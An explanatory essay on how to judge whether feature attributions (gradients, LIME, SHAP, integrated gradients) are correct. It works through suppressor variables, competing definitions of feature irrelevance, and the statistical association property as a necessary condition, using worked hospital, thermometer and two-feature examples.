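# Evaluating whether feature attributions are correct: necessary and sufficient conditions

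## Feature attributions and what it means to evaluate one

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each input of a machine-learning model, that measures how much each input mattered to the model's output. Attributions are a central tool of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make models' behaviour understandable to people. Users usually see them as a heatmap over an image, highlighted words in a text or a bar chart of a patient's characteristics. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute the scores, and the results often conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Anyone who relies on an attribution therefore needs a way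 to tell whether it is a good one.

### A model, its features and its target

Suppose a hospital wants to predict a disease from a patient's blood pressure and age. Those two measurements are the features, the disease is the target, and the model is the function that turns the features into a prediction. Engineers train the model on past patients with known diagnoses, then apply it to new patients.

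The outline of this case comes from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026). The disease is associated with blood pressure but not with age. However, normal blood pressure rises with age, so a reading of 150 means something different in a 30-year-old patient than in an 80-year-old. Age is a suppressor variable here, a feature that is independent of the target but helps prediction by letting the model subtract noise from another feature.

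Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let the average blood pressure at any age be 100 plus half the age, and let the excess over that average be the sign of disease. A sensible model then computes a risk score of

0.02 × (blood pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age),

which puts a weight of 0.02 on blood pressure and −0.01 on age. The average patient, aged 60 with a blood pressure of 130, scores 0. A patient aged 70 with a blood pressure of 150 is 15 points above the average for that age and scores 0.30. An attribution has to divide this 0.30 between the two features.

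### How the main methods produce scores

**Gradients.** Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes when one feature changes slightly. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used the gradient to explain single predictions. An entry's sign shows whether raising the feature would raise or lower the prediction, and its size shows how strongly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did the same for images, where the highest-scoring pixels are those where a small change moves the output most.

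**LIME**, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The linear model's weights are the scores.

**Shapley values (SHAP).** The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats features as the players. The method starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much each one shifts the expected prediction. A feature's score is its average shift over every possible order. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction being explained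 and the average prediction.

**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from it to the real input, accumulating the gradient on the way. For an input x, a baseline x′ and a model F, the score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

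and the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score is the weight times the feature's distance from its average. That gives the 70-year-old patient 0.02 × 20 = +0.40 for blood pressure and −0.01 × 10 = −0.10 for age. But blood pressure and age are not independent, and Lundberg and Lee treat independence only as a simplification. Suppose instead that age accounts for half the variance in blood pressure and both follow bell curves. If blood pressure comes first, a reading of 150 suggests a patient of about 80 whose blood pressure is 10 points above the average for that age, so the expected score is 0.20. Learning that the patient is only 70 then raises it to 0.30. If age comes first, the expected score stays at 0, because the average 70-year-old scores 0, and learning the blood pressure then raises it to 0.30. Averaging the two orders gives +0.25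 for blood pressure and +0.05 for age, so the score for age changes sign even though the model and the patient are the same.

| Method | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.02 per point | −0.01 per year |
| SHAP, assuming independent features | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| SHAP, allowing for their correlation | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, average patient as baseline | +0.40 | −0.10 |
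| Integrated gradients, all zeros as baseline | +3.00 | −0.70 |

None of these rows contains a mistake. The last one looks odd because it compares the patient with someone of age zero and blood pressure zero, for whom the model returns −2. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two features, and they conclude that every attribution method defines importance through assumptions of this kind. So disagreement between two methods does not show whether to discard either one.

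All the scores in the table are local, meaning they concern one prediction. A global attribution gives each feature a single score for the model as a whole, which can differ from the feature's local scores. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise points inside a triangle. Both coordinates matter equally over the whole dataset, but along two of the triangle's edges the classifier's answer depends almost entirely on one coordinate. A method can therefore be right about the model in general and still mislead a doctor about a particular patient.

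### What people want attributions for

Haufe and colleagues sort the uses of feature attributions into three groups. The most familiar is checking and correcting a model and its data. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the model had learned a quirk of the message headers that could not be seen from its accuracy.

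A second use is scientific discovery. If a model predicts a disease from thousands of genetic variants, its attributions might point researchers to a combination that nobody had suspected, which they could test by experiment.

The third is finding what to change in the world. For example, when a bank's model rejects a loan application, an attribution might identify salary as the thing to raise. When an intensive-care model predicts death, clinicians might look among its features for something to treat. This use places much stricter requirements on the scores, because a change that affects the model's output may not affect the target. Entering a younger age for the hospital's patient would raise the risk score without changing the disease.

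Reading a score for the wrong purpose can cause harm. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Measured glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Shapley values computed from such data give high carbohydrate intake a negative score, because a large breakfast accounts for part of a high glucose reading and leaves less of it to attribute to diabetes. A reader could easily take the negative score to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) warn in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that such misconceptions could lead users to take harmful actions.

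### False positives and false negatives

An attribution can be wrong in two ways. A false-positive attribution is a substantial score on an irrelevant feature, and a false-negative attribution is a near-zero score on a relevant feature. Both terms depend on a definition of relevance, and researchers use several.

Sundararajan and colleagues define correctness by the model's function alone. They require a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on, which rules out false positives in their sense. They also require a nonzero score for a feature when the input and the baseline differ only in that feature but give different predictions, which rules out one kind of false negative. Plain gradients fail the second requirement. For example, a function might rise from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stay flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the outputs differ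 by 1, but the gradient at the input is zero. Likewise, if a hospital model's risk score levels off at very high blood pressure, the gradient would give blood pressure no importance for patients in that range.

By this standard, the attribution of −0.10 to age in the hospital model is not an error, because the function contains age. Someone who counts a feature as relevant only if it is statistically associated with the disease would call this attribution a false positive.

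### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for something if the thing cannot hold without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses an elephant as an example. If being an elephant guarantees having a trunk, then an animal without a trunk is not an elephant, so a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. A trunk may not be sufficient, because being an elephant could take more than having a trunk.

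A test of a necessary condition can show that an attribution method is incorrect, but passing the test doesn't show that the method is correct. For example, suppose a good explanation must leave irrelevant features unmarked. A method that marks them fails, whatever its other merits. But a method that gives every feature a score of zero passes, even though it explains nothing.

A single counterexample is enough to reject a method as a general tool, though many of its individual explanations may still be fine. Haufe and colleagues favour testing on synthetic data with known answers, but they grant that passing such a benchmark only partly validates a method, because no benchmark covers every realistic setting. Whether a condition is necessary also depends on what the attribution is for. Haufe and colleagues call association with the target "necessary, though not sufficient" for the purposes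 they list, but a developer who wants to delete unused inputs has a different purpose. A score of zero for age would suggest dropping it, and the hospital model would get worse.

Rejection also assumes that the test measures what it should. If a heatmap highlights the background of a photograph, the attribution method may be at fault, or the model may be relying on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical evaluation they could think of separated faults in the method from faults in the model and from artefacts of altering the data, so they turned to axioms. Axioms avoid this problem, but people can still dispute whether they are the right ones.

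### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) classifies evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

- **Functional evaluation** involves no human participants. A researcher computes some proxy for quality, for example how often a method marks features known to be irrelevant, or a faithfulness metric, which estimates how accurately the scores reflect what the model computes. It is cheap and repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy.
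- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses real people on simplified tasks, often lay people instead of specialists. In forward simulation, participants would see the patient's blood pressure, age and scores and predict the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong about the patient.
- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts the explanations in front of their intended users doing their real work, here doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether the work improves. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by other people are an important baseline for comparison.

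The last kind is the most expensive and comes closest to what a hospital wants to know, but it still does not check the scores directly. Doctors might diagnose better only because an extra display makes them slow down. Haufe and colleagues point out that an expert may also reject a correct explanation because the model has picked up a pattern that medicine does not yet know about. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the three kinds of evaluation to inform one another, with real tasks shaping the simplified ones and performance on the proxies reflecting performance in real settings. Whether the proxies in use do reflect it is an empirical question.

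Much recent work on attribution concentrates on one proxy, removing false positives. For example, Martin and Haufe modify the Shapley value so that the carbohydrates in the breakfast example receive no importance for diabetes. The doctor who reads the new scores will no longer be tempted to prescribe large breakfasts. Using this proxy to judge whether an explanation is good involves two separate claims. One is that marking no irrelevant features is necessary for a good explanation, and the other is that it is sufficient. Either claim could be true without the other, and the truth of both could depend on how "irrelevant" is defined and what the doctor wants the explanation for.

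## Four meanings of an irrelevant feature

Someone who calls a feature irrelevant may be talking about the model, the data or the world. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) reviews the definitions in use and treats them as different scientific questions rather than competing estimates of one quantity. Four definitions cover most disagreements about attributions.

- A feature is *functionally irrelevant* if the model's function does not depend on it. Changing that input while holding the others fixed never changes the output. In symbols, f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for some function g, where x₋ⱼ stands for every feature except feature j.
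- A feature is *marginally irrelevant* if it is independent of the target on its own, written Xⱼ ⊥ Y. A person who knew only this feature could predict the target no better than a person who knew nothing.
- A feature is *conditionally irrelevant* if it is independent of the target given all the other features, written Xⱼ ⊥ Y | X₋ⱼ. A person who already knew the other features would learn nothing more about the target from it.
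- A feature is *causally irrelevant* if changing it in the world would not change the target.

An engineer can check functional irrelevance using only the model. The other three definitions concern the target and don't depend on any model. Under the statistical association property (SAP), a proposed requirement for attribution methods, a method must not mark marginally irrelevant features as important.

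A "spurious" feature is usually one that is associated with the target but does not cause it, so it is marginally relevant but causally irrelevant. Age in the hospital example is not spurious in this sense, because it has no association with the disease. Usage varies, though. Martin and Haufe call the link between carbohydrates and diabetes spurious, although it appears only among patients with the same measured glucose. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) uses the word for correlations that lead a method to credit features that carry no information of their own.

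### Five test cases

The hospital's age variable is the first case, a suppressor.

The second is an exclusive-or rule, which the model computes. A hallway has a light switch at each end, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. If people leave the switches up or down at random, one switch alone gives no information about the light, but the two together determine whether it is on.

For the third meaning, suppose one agency supplied most of the horse pictures in a photo archive and stamped its watermark on them. A model trained to recognise horses uses the watermark, even though the horse is clearly visible in every horse picture and the other pixels are enough to determine the label.

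The last two meanings are simpler. The hospital's database stores blood pressure in two identical columns, and the model uses only one. The database also holds a random record number, which the model does not use.

| Feature | Functional | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (suppressor) | relevant | irrelevant | relevant | irrelevant |
| One light switch (exclusive-or) | relevant | irrelevant | relevant | relevant |
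| Watermark the model uses | relevant | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Duplicate column the model ignores | irrelevant | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Record number (unused noise) | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |

No two definitions agree on all five cases. A developer looking for shortcuts wants the watermark to get a high score, but for a scientist who wants to know what makes an animal a horse, that score is a false positive.

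Some of these entries depend on details. The light switch is causally relevant because flipping it always changes that particular light. The formal definition in Raskutti and colleagues compares the target's distribution over a whole population. Under that definition the switch would count as irrelevant, because half the lights would still be on if someone fixed one switch in the up position in every hallway. They nevertheless class such features as causally relevant in their own simulations, as the table does. The watermark would become conditionally relevant if fog hid some of the horses, since it would then add information that the other pixels lack.

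Under the conditional definition, both blood pressure columns are irrelevant, because a doctor who knows one learns nothing more from the other. An engineer who deleted every conditionally irrelevant feature would therefore lose all the blood pressure data. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. Their assumption still allows near-duplicates, each of which can seem to add almost nothing when the other is known.

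The definitions coincide under special conditions, and Raskutti and colleagues prove several such cases. Functional and conditional irrelevance match when the target is an exact, well-behaved function of the features, the model is that function, and each feature can still vary once the others are fixed. Marginal irrelevance matches their population-wide version of causal irrelevance when experimenters assign the feature at random, because no common cause can then link it to the target. Hospital records seldom meet either condition, because diseases are not exact functions of a few measurements and nobody assigns features such as age at random.

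A feature can also be conditionally irrelevant even though it is a cause. Suppose salt raises the risk of a stroke only by raising blood pressure. Among patients with the same blood pressure, salt intake would then give no further information about strokes, but eating less salt would still prevent some strokes.

### Does the model use the feature?

Haufe and colleagues give an example in which even functional relevance becomes hard to interpret. Let

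X₁ = Y − X₂,

where X₂ is independent of the target Y. The model X₁ + X₂ recovers Y exactly.

For example, X₁ could be the reading of a faulty thermometer, Y the true temperature, and X₂ the number of degrees by which the thermometer reads too low. This error varies randomly and independently of the true temperature. If the true temperature is 24 degrees and the thermometer reads 2 degrees low, it shows 22, and the model returns 22 + 2 = 24.

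If someone edits the input X₂ from 2 to 5 without changing the reading, the output rises to 27. But if the fault worsens from 2 degrees to 5, the thermometer shows 19, and the model still returns 19 + 5 = 24. The worsening fault affects the output directly, with a slope of +1, and through the reading, with a slope of −1, so the two effects cancel.

There is a good case that the model uses X₂, since its weight is as large as that of X₁ and predictions get worse without it. If the temperature and the fault vary equally and both follow bell curves, the reading alone leaves half the variance in temperature unexplained. But one could also argue that the model does not use X₂, because the output is statistically independent of X₂ and no real change in X₂ changes the output. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such examples cast doubt on the notion of a model "using a feature".

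That conclusion seems too strong. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the true property of an object from the number fed into the algorithm, and this distinction resolves most of the puzzle. The model uses the number to keep the property from affecting the output. An attribution that reports only "X₂: important" does not show what the model uses the number for.

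The omission matters when the feature is a protected attribute. Suppose a hiring test underrates women by a fixed number of points and a model adds those points back. The model would violate a ban on using sex as an input, but that input might be the only reason it satisfies demographic parity, which requires hiring scores to be statistically independent of sex. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical version, in which a disease marker has a different normal level in each sex. A clinician who sees that sex influences the model could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

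### True to the model or true to the data

Because SHAP reveals features one at a time, it needs a rule for filling in the ones that are still hidden. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two such rules. For a set S of revealed features, they are

- observational: E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which draws the hidden features from cases that share the revealed values;
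- interventional: E[f(x_S, X_R)], which draws the hidden features R from the whole population, whatever the revealed values are.

This choice is why the 70-year-old patient's age scored +0.05 under the observational rule and −0.10 under the interventional one. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational rule but approximated it with the interventional one. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most common software packages use the interventional rule.

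Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong. A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the real world. An input's contribution is therefore the effect of setting that input, which does not change the others. So the hidden inputs should keep their usual distribution.

Their example is a duplicate feature that the model ignores. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both features are always equal and are 1 half the time. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Under the observational rule, revealing X₂ first raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, because X₁ must also be 1. Revealing X₂ second adds nothing. X₂'s score is therefore the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25, or half of the total credit. The interventional rule gives X₂ a score of 0.

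Chen and colleagues use an experiment to support the interventional rule when the aim is to explain a model. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each of the two kinds of SHAP score, then set up to ten of the top features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly how far setting that feature to its average moves the model's log odds. The experiment shows what the scores mean, but gives less evidence about whether they would help a real applicant, whose other entries might change along with a higher salary.

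The main objection to the interventional rule is that it runs the model on impossible inputs, such as a very high body mass index with a very small waist. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for observational Shapley values, points out that such combinations never appeared in training and that the model's output for them has little practical relevance. Features can therefore get strange scores because of the model's output for patients who could not exist, even if the model behaves perfectly on every real patient.

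The observational rule also has an advantage when the user cares more about nature than about a particular model. Chen and colleagues took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that keeps few features and tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by observational scores recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by interventional scores, because the observational rule also gives credit to genes that the Lasso dropped but that are correlated with the ones it kept.

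The same spreading of credit can reveal a hidden dependence. Chen and colleagues used four features, not including body mass index, to predict death within five years in health-survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index still received observational credit because it correlates with the model's features. Janzing and colleagues would count this as an error, but Chen and colleagues see it as a way to detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive attribute its designers removed. They concede that simpler checks, such as correlation analysis, could also find stand-ins.

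They conclude that the choice of rule depends on the application. That is true, but the second half of their gene experiment weakens the case for observational scores. When they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that itself shares weight among correlated features, interventional scores also recovered more true genes than they had with the Lasso. Switching to the Elastic Net worked about as well as using observational scores, and fitting it took seconds, while computing the observational scores took six hours.

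"True to the data" is also ambiguous, since a feature can be marginally relevant but conditionally irrelevant. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.6, only one of which determined the target. A Shapley measure assigned importance to both. They propose as a minimal axiom that a feature's importance be zero exactly when the feature is conditionally irrelevant, which rules out Shapley values for this purpose. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), however, defends the observational rule for identifying which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data.

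*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a third rule, which fills in hidden features according to how the revealed ones would affect them in the world and splits each feature's effect into direct and indirect parts. The thermometer example shows how the three rules differ. Suppose the average temperature is 20 degrees and the average fault is 0, again with equal variances and normal distributions. The prediction of 24 is then 4 degrees above average.

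| Rule | Reading X₁ | Fault X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Observational | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Causal | +3.0 | +1.0 |

The fault's causal score of +1 combines a direct effect of +2 and an indirect effect of −1. The indirect effect only partly cancels the direct effect because it disappears in the ordering that fixes the reading first. All three rules therefore give a nonzero score to a feature that is independent of both the target and the output, and choosing any one of them would still leave suppressors with nonzero scores. Martin and Haufe conclude more broadly that interpreting such scores requires knowing what causes what, as well as having the model and the data.

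### Which measures detect which associations

Scientists often want to learn about data through a model, so they need to know what a nonzero score implies. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) worked this out for global measures based on prediction error in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. They stress that no single score can reveal more than one type of association.

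| Measure | Procedure | What a nonzero score implies | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation feature importance | Shuffle the feature across cases and record the rise in error | Marginal association | The feature is independent of the others given the target |
| Leave-one-covariate-in | Compare a model using only this feature with a constant prediction | Marginal association | Both models are optimal |
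| Conditional feature importance | Replace the feature with random values that fit the other features | Conditional association | None, if the replacement values are drawn correctly |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | Retrain without the feature and record the rise in error | Conditional association | Both models are optimal |
| SAGE, observational version | Divide the model's predictive performance among features by Shapley values | Association given at least one set of other features, possibly the empty set | The model is optimal |

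A score of zero is harder to interpret. A feature might affect how much the target varies without affecting its average, and using it would not improve a model that predicts only averages. For most of these measures, a zero implies irrelevance only if the model optimally predicts the target's full probability distribution. Permutation importance also requires independence assumptions.

Permutation importance is popular and takes little compute, but its condition often fails. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases in which X₂ was a nearly exact copy of X₁ and neither was related to the target. A linear model with interactions explained over 99% of the variance but still contained the expression 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts cancel in the original data. Shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation, so the error rises and both features look important. As in the thermometer example,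 editing the inputs destroys a relationship that always holds in the data.

The type of model also affects how much importance correlated features receive. In a simulation in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025), a linear model gave almost no weight to three features that were merely correlated with the two important ones. With a random forest, permutation importance and SAGE assigned importance to all three, but a conditional measure did not.

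*Relative feature importance*, which König and colleagues introduced, lets the analyst choose which other features to hold fixed. A doctor could use it to ask whether two cheap blood tests make an expensive third one unnecessary. Freiesleben and colleagues want scientists to start from such questions. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), they propose that scientists treat the behaviour of the whole model as evidence about the world, using measures they call property descriptors, and report the uncertainty of each.

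Raskutti and colleagues tested how much the choice of definition affects a method's apparent accuracy. They ran a range of importance measures on ten kinds of synthetic data and calculated what share of each measure's total score went to irrelevant features. They then changed the definition of "irrelevant" and kept the scores the same. One dataset contained pairs of nearly identical features, and the formula for the target used both features in each pair. Integrated gradients and permutation importance gave both features high scores. These scores were correct under the functional definition, but one feature in each pair was a false positive under the conditional definition.

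## Association with the target as a necessary condition

A critic who calls an attribution method incorrect must first defend a definition of relevance if the same score can be right under one definition and wrong under another. Haufe and colleagues defend marginal association, arguing that the main uses of attributions make sense only if the marked features are associated with the target. They also argue that popular methods often mark features without this association.

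### The statistical association property

A method has the SAP if a statistically significant nonzero score always indicates that the feature is associated with the target:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ not (Xⱼ ⊥ Y),

where eⱼ is the score of feature j. The word "significant" excuses small scores that arise by chance in a finite dataset.

The implication holds in only one direction, so a method may leave an associated feature unmarked, for instance because the model doesn't use it. The definition also doesn't mention the model, so a method could mark a feature that the model doesn't use and still have the SAP. Finally, the definition applies to each feature separately, which is a problem when features are informative only in combination.

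Wilming and colleagues proposed the condition in *Scrutinizing XAI* as an outer limit on which features any method could reasonably mark as important. One advantage is that researchers can check it on real data by testing each feature for statistical dependence on the target.

Under the SAP, an attribution method may mark confounded features but not suppressors. *Feature salience* (2026) distinguishes the two by their causal structure. In confounding, an unobserved variable influences both the feature and the target, which makes the feature informative. In suppression, the target and the suppressor both influence a third variable, as disease (the target) and age (the suppressor) both influence blood pressure.

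### A suppressor with two features

Wilming and colleagues, in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods*, analyse an example small enough to calculate every score exactly. The target y equals a signal z, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The features are

x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂,

where η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed noise with mean 0, variances 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8. The second feature contains no signal, so it is independent of the target. But because the two noises are correlated, x₂ reveals much of the noise in x₁.

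The best estimate of η₁ from x₂ is the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations times x₂:

0.8 × √(0.8/0.5) × x₂ ≈ 1.01x₂.

Subtracting this estimate from x₁ leaves the signal plus noise with a smaller variance, 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288. The optimal classifier predicts +1 when x₁ − 1.01x₂ is positive. Its weights are about 0.70 on x₁ and −0.71 on x₂ when scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

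A classifier that uses only x₁ makes a mistake when the noise deviates by more than 1/√0.8 ≈ 1.12 standard deviations in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is about 87%. With both features, the noise must deviate by more than 1/√0.288 ≈ 1.86 standard deviations to cause a mistake, and accuracy rises to about 97%. Adding the suppressor therefore prevents about three quarters of the errors.

For example, take the input x₁ = −0.3, x₂ = −1.0. Given x₁ alone, the probability of class +1 is 32%. But x₂ suggests that noise lowered x₁ by about 1.01, so the signal was probably positive, and given both features the probability is 99%. The classifier's output, 0.70x₁ − 0.71x₂, is 0.50. Common methods explain this output as follows.

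| Method | x₁ (informative) | x₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, average input as baseline | −0.21 | +0.71 |
| SHAP, interventional | −0.21 | +0.71 |
| SHAP, observational | +0.13 | +0.37 |

In every row, the feature that is independent of the target has the larger score. Keeping only the top-scoring features would therefore not fix the problem. Wilming and colleagues also describe a version with noise variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, where the suppressor's weight is about twice that of the informative feature.

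### Which methods mark it

For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so it marks x₂ whenever the noises are correlated. LIME fits a linear model to the original and recovers approximately the same weights. Integrated gradients multiply each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline. A partial dependence plot, which shows the average output as one feature varies, is a sloping line for x₂. Wilming and colleagues prove that all of these methods, along with permutation importance and scores based on removing a feature, mark the suppressor x₂. According to Haufe and colleagues, earlier work had shown the same for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through a neural network to the inputs.

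A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. For the input above, this change moves x₁ from −0.3 to −0.65 and x₂ from −1.0 to −0.64, so about half of it is in a feature that has no association with the class.

Shapley values depend on the value function, which assigns a worth to each set of revealed features. Both versions of SHAP attribute importance to the suppressor, x₂, but for different reasons. The interventional version gives x₂ a score equal to its weight times its value. Under the observational version, revealing x₂ first leaves the expected output at 0, because every value of x₂ is equally common in the two classes. Its whole score comes from the order that reveals x₁ first, where x₂ helps to separate the signal in x₁ from the noise.

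A third value function is R², the share of the target's variance that a linear model explains. If an analyst fits a separate model for each set of features, R² is 56% with x₁ alone and 78% with x₁ and the suppressor, and the suppressor gets half of the gain. But if the analyst fits only the two-feature model and splits its R² between the features by multiplying each weight by that feature's correlation with the target, the suppressor gets zero. Martin and Haufe caution that this zero holds only for this example and this approximation.

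A few methods also give the suppressor an attribution of zero, including one that Haufe designed for this purpose and one that plots the model's average output among cases with each value of x₂. They all use the data as well as the model. Wilming and colleagues conclude that even the simplest model with several features cannot be understood without knowing how its training data are distributed.

### The argument for necessity

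The case for the SAP has three premises:

1. People who see a high score conclude that the feature is informative about the target.
2. That conclusion is safe only if the method has the SAP.
3. Popular methods do not have the SAP.

It follows that popular methods do not support the conclusions people draw from them.

The claim about people is empirical, and there is little evidence for it. Wilming and colleagues call it a minimal assumption and "believe" that humans typically make it, but they did not survey users. They do point to published interpretations, such as the LIME paper's suggestion that a doctor could decide whether to trust a flu diagnosis by looking at the highlighted symptoms.

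Trained researchers have also read weights as facts about the target in at least one clear case. Price and colleagues trained a model to distinguish young adults with and without a history of childhood maltreatment, using brain measurements along with age, gender, psychopathology and other variables. From the model's weights, they concluded that maltreated people have specific alterations in the cortex. Winter, Goltermann and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting weights of multimodal machine learning models*, object that the results provide no information about a unique association between brain structure and maltreatment. They attribute the problem to well-known links between maltreatment and the clinical variables, rather than to suppression.

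The second premise is close to a tautology. If a method sometimes marks features that are independent of the target, a mark cannot guarantee association. But a doctor who already knows that a disease is unrelated to age can discount the score for age. Other users may not need a guarantee. If nine out of ten marked genes were associated with a disease, a laboratory might be willing to test all ten. How much the lack of the SAP matters then depends on how common suppressors are, which Wilming and colleagues say is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

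The third premise is the most secure, because the two-feature example proves it for each method listed above.

### Testing the argument on each purpose

Haufe and colleagues claim that the SAP is necessary for all the purposes they list, but the claim is more convincing for some purposes than for others.

Suppose an attribution method gives lighting a high score, showing that an image classifier relies on it. If photographers shot one class mostly indoors, the lighting is confounded with the class and the classifier may fail elsewhere. If the lighting varies in the same way in both classes and the classifier only corrects for it, there may be nothing to fix. A high score alone is consistent with both cases. If the method has the SAP, however, a high score means the lighting is associated with the class, which rules out the second case.

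But a developer who relied only on a method with the SAP could miss inputs that make the model fragile. In the two-feature example, suppose the hospital or factory replaces a sensor and the two noises become independent. The model still subtracts 1.01x₂, which now adds noise instead of removing it. Accuracy falls from 97% to 81%, below the 87% that x₁ achieves alone. A method with the SAP would not have marked x₂. So the SAP is necessary for concluding that a marked feature may be a shortcut, but finding fragile inputs like x₂ requires scores that violate it.

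In the hiring example, sex gets a high score because the model uses it to undo the test's bias against women. Haufe and colleagues say that a regulator who sees such a score when checking for discrimination still has to find out whether the model is exploiting information that sex carries about job performance or using sex to remove an irrelevant influence.

If performance does not differ between the sexes, a method with the SAP does not mark sex. That would be the right answer for a regulator who wants to know whether the model exploits a difference in performance, but the wrong one under a law against treating applicants with identical test results differently, because the model does treat them differently. If the method did mark sex, that would not prove that the model exploits a difference in performance, because performance might differ slightly between the sexes in the data even though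 the model uses sex only to correct the test.

**Scientific discovery.** Wilming and colleagues observe that when a method highlights a brain region in a model of a neurological disease, researchers typically discuss the region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease. If the region only helps the model cancel out noise, follow-up studies will find no link to the disease. The SAP is necessary for researchers who want a list of correlates. But discovery also includes finding combinations of genes, and the individual genes in a combination might have no association with the disease.

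**Finding what to change.** A doctor looking for a treatment needs to find a cause of the disease. A method with the SAP would help by excluding suppressors, and it would rule out few causes because most causes are associated with their effects. It could still select symptoms, and Haufe and colleagues note that treating a symptom may not change the underlying condition. In the two-feature example, changing either feature would not affect the class.

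The SAP can also exclude real causes. Suppose doctors adjust each patient's insulin so well that blood sugar is statistically independent of the dose. Changing the dose would still change blood sugar immediately. Wilming and colleagues consider such cancellations "rather irrelevant in practice", but successful treatment tends to produce them, and treatments are what a doctor would want to find. The SAP is therefore a sensible filter for finding treatments, but not strictly a necessary condition.

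Even where the SAP is a necessary condition, satisfying it guarantees little about the size or sign of a score. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target. Suppose x₂ contains a trace of the signal, with x₂ = 0.05z + η₂. On its own, x₂ now classifies 53% of cases correctly instead of 50%, and the optimal weights change only slightly, to 0.71 and −0.70. Marking x₂ as important no longer violates the SAP, but anyone who read its weight of −0.70 as a strong negative association with the target would be wrong, because the association is weak and positive.

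### The developer's objection

The nonzero score for x₂ is correct when a developer asks which inputs a model uses, because the developer is not drawing a conclusion about the target. Deleting x₂ because of a zero score would reduce accuracy by ten percentage points, just as dropping age would harm the hospital model.

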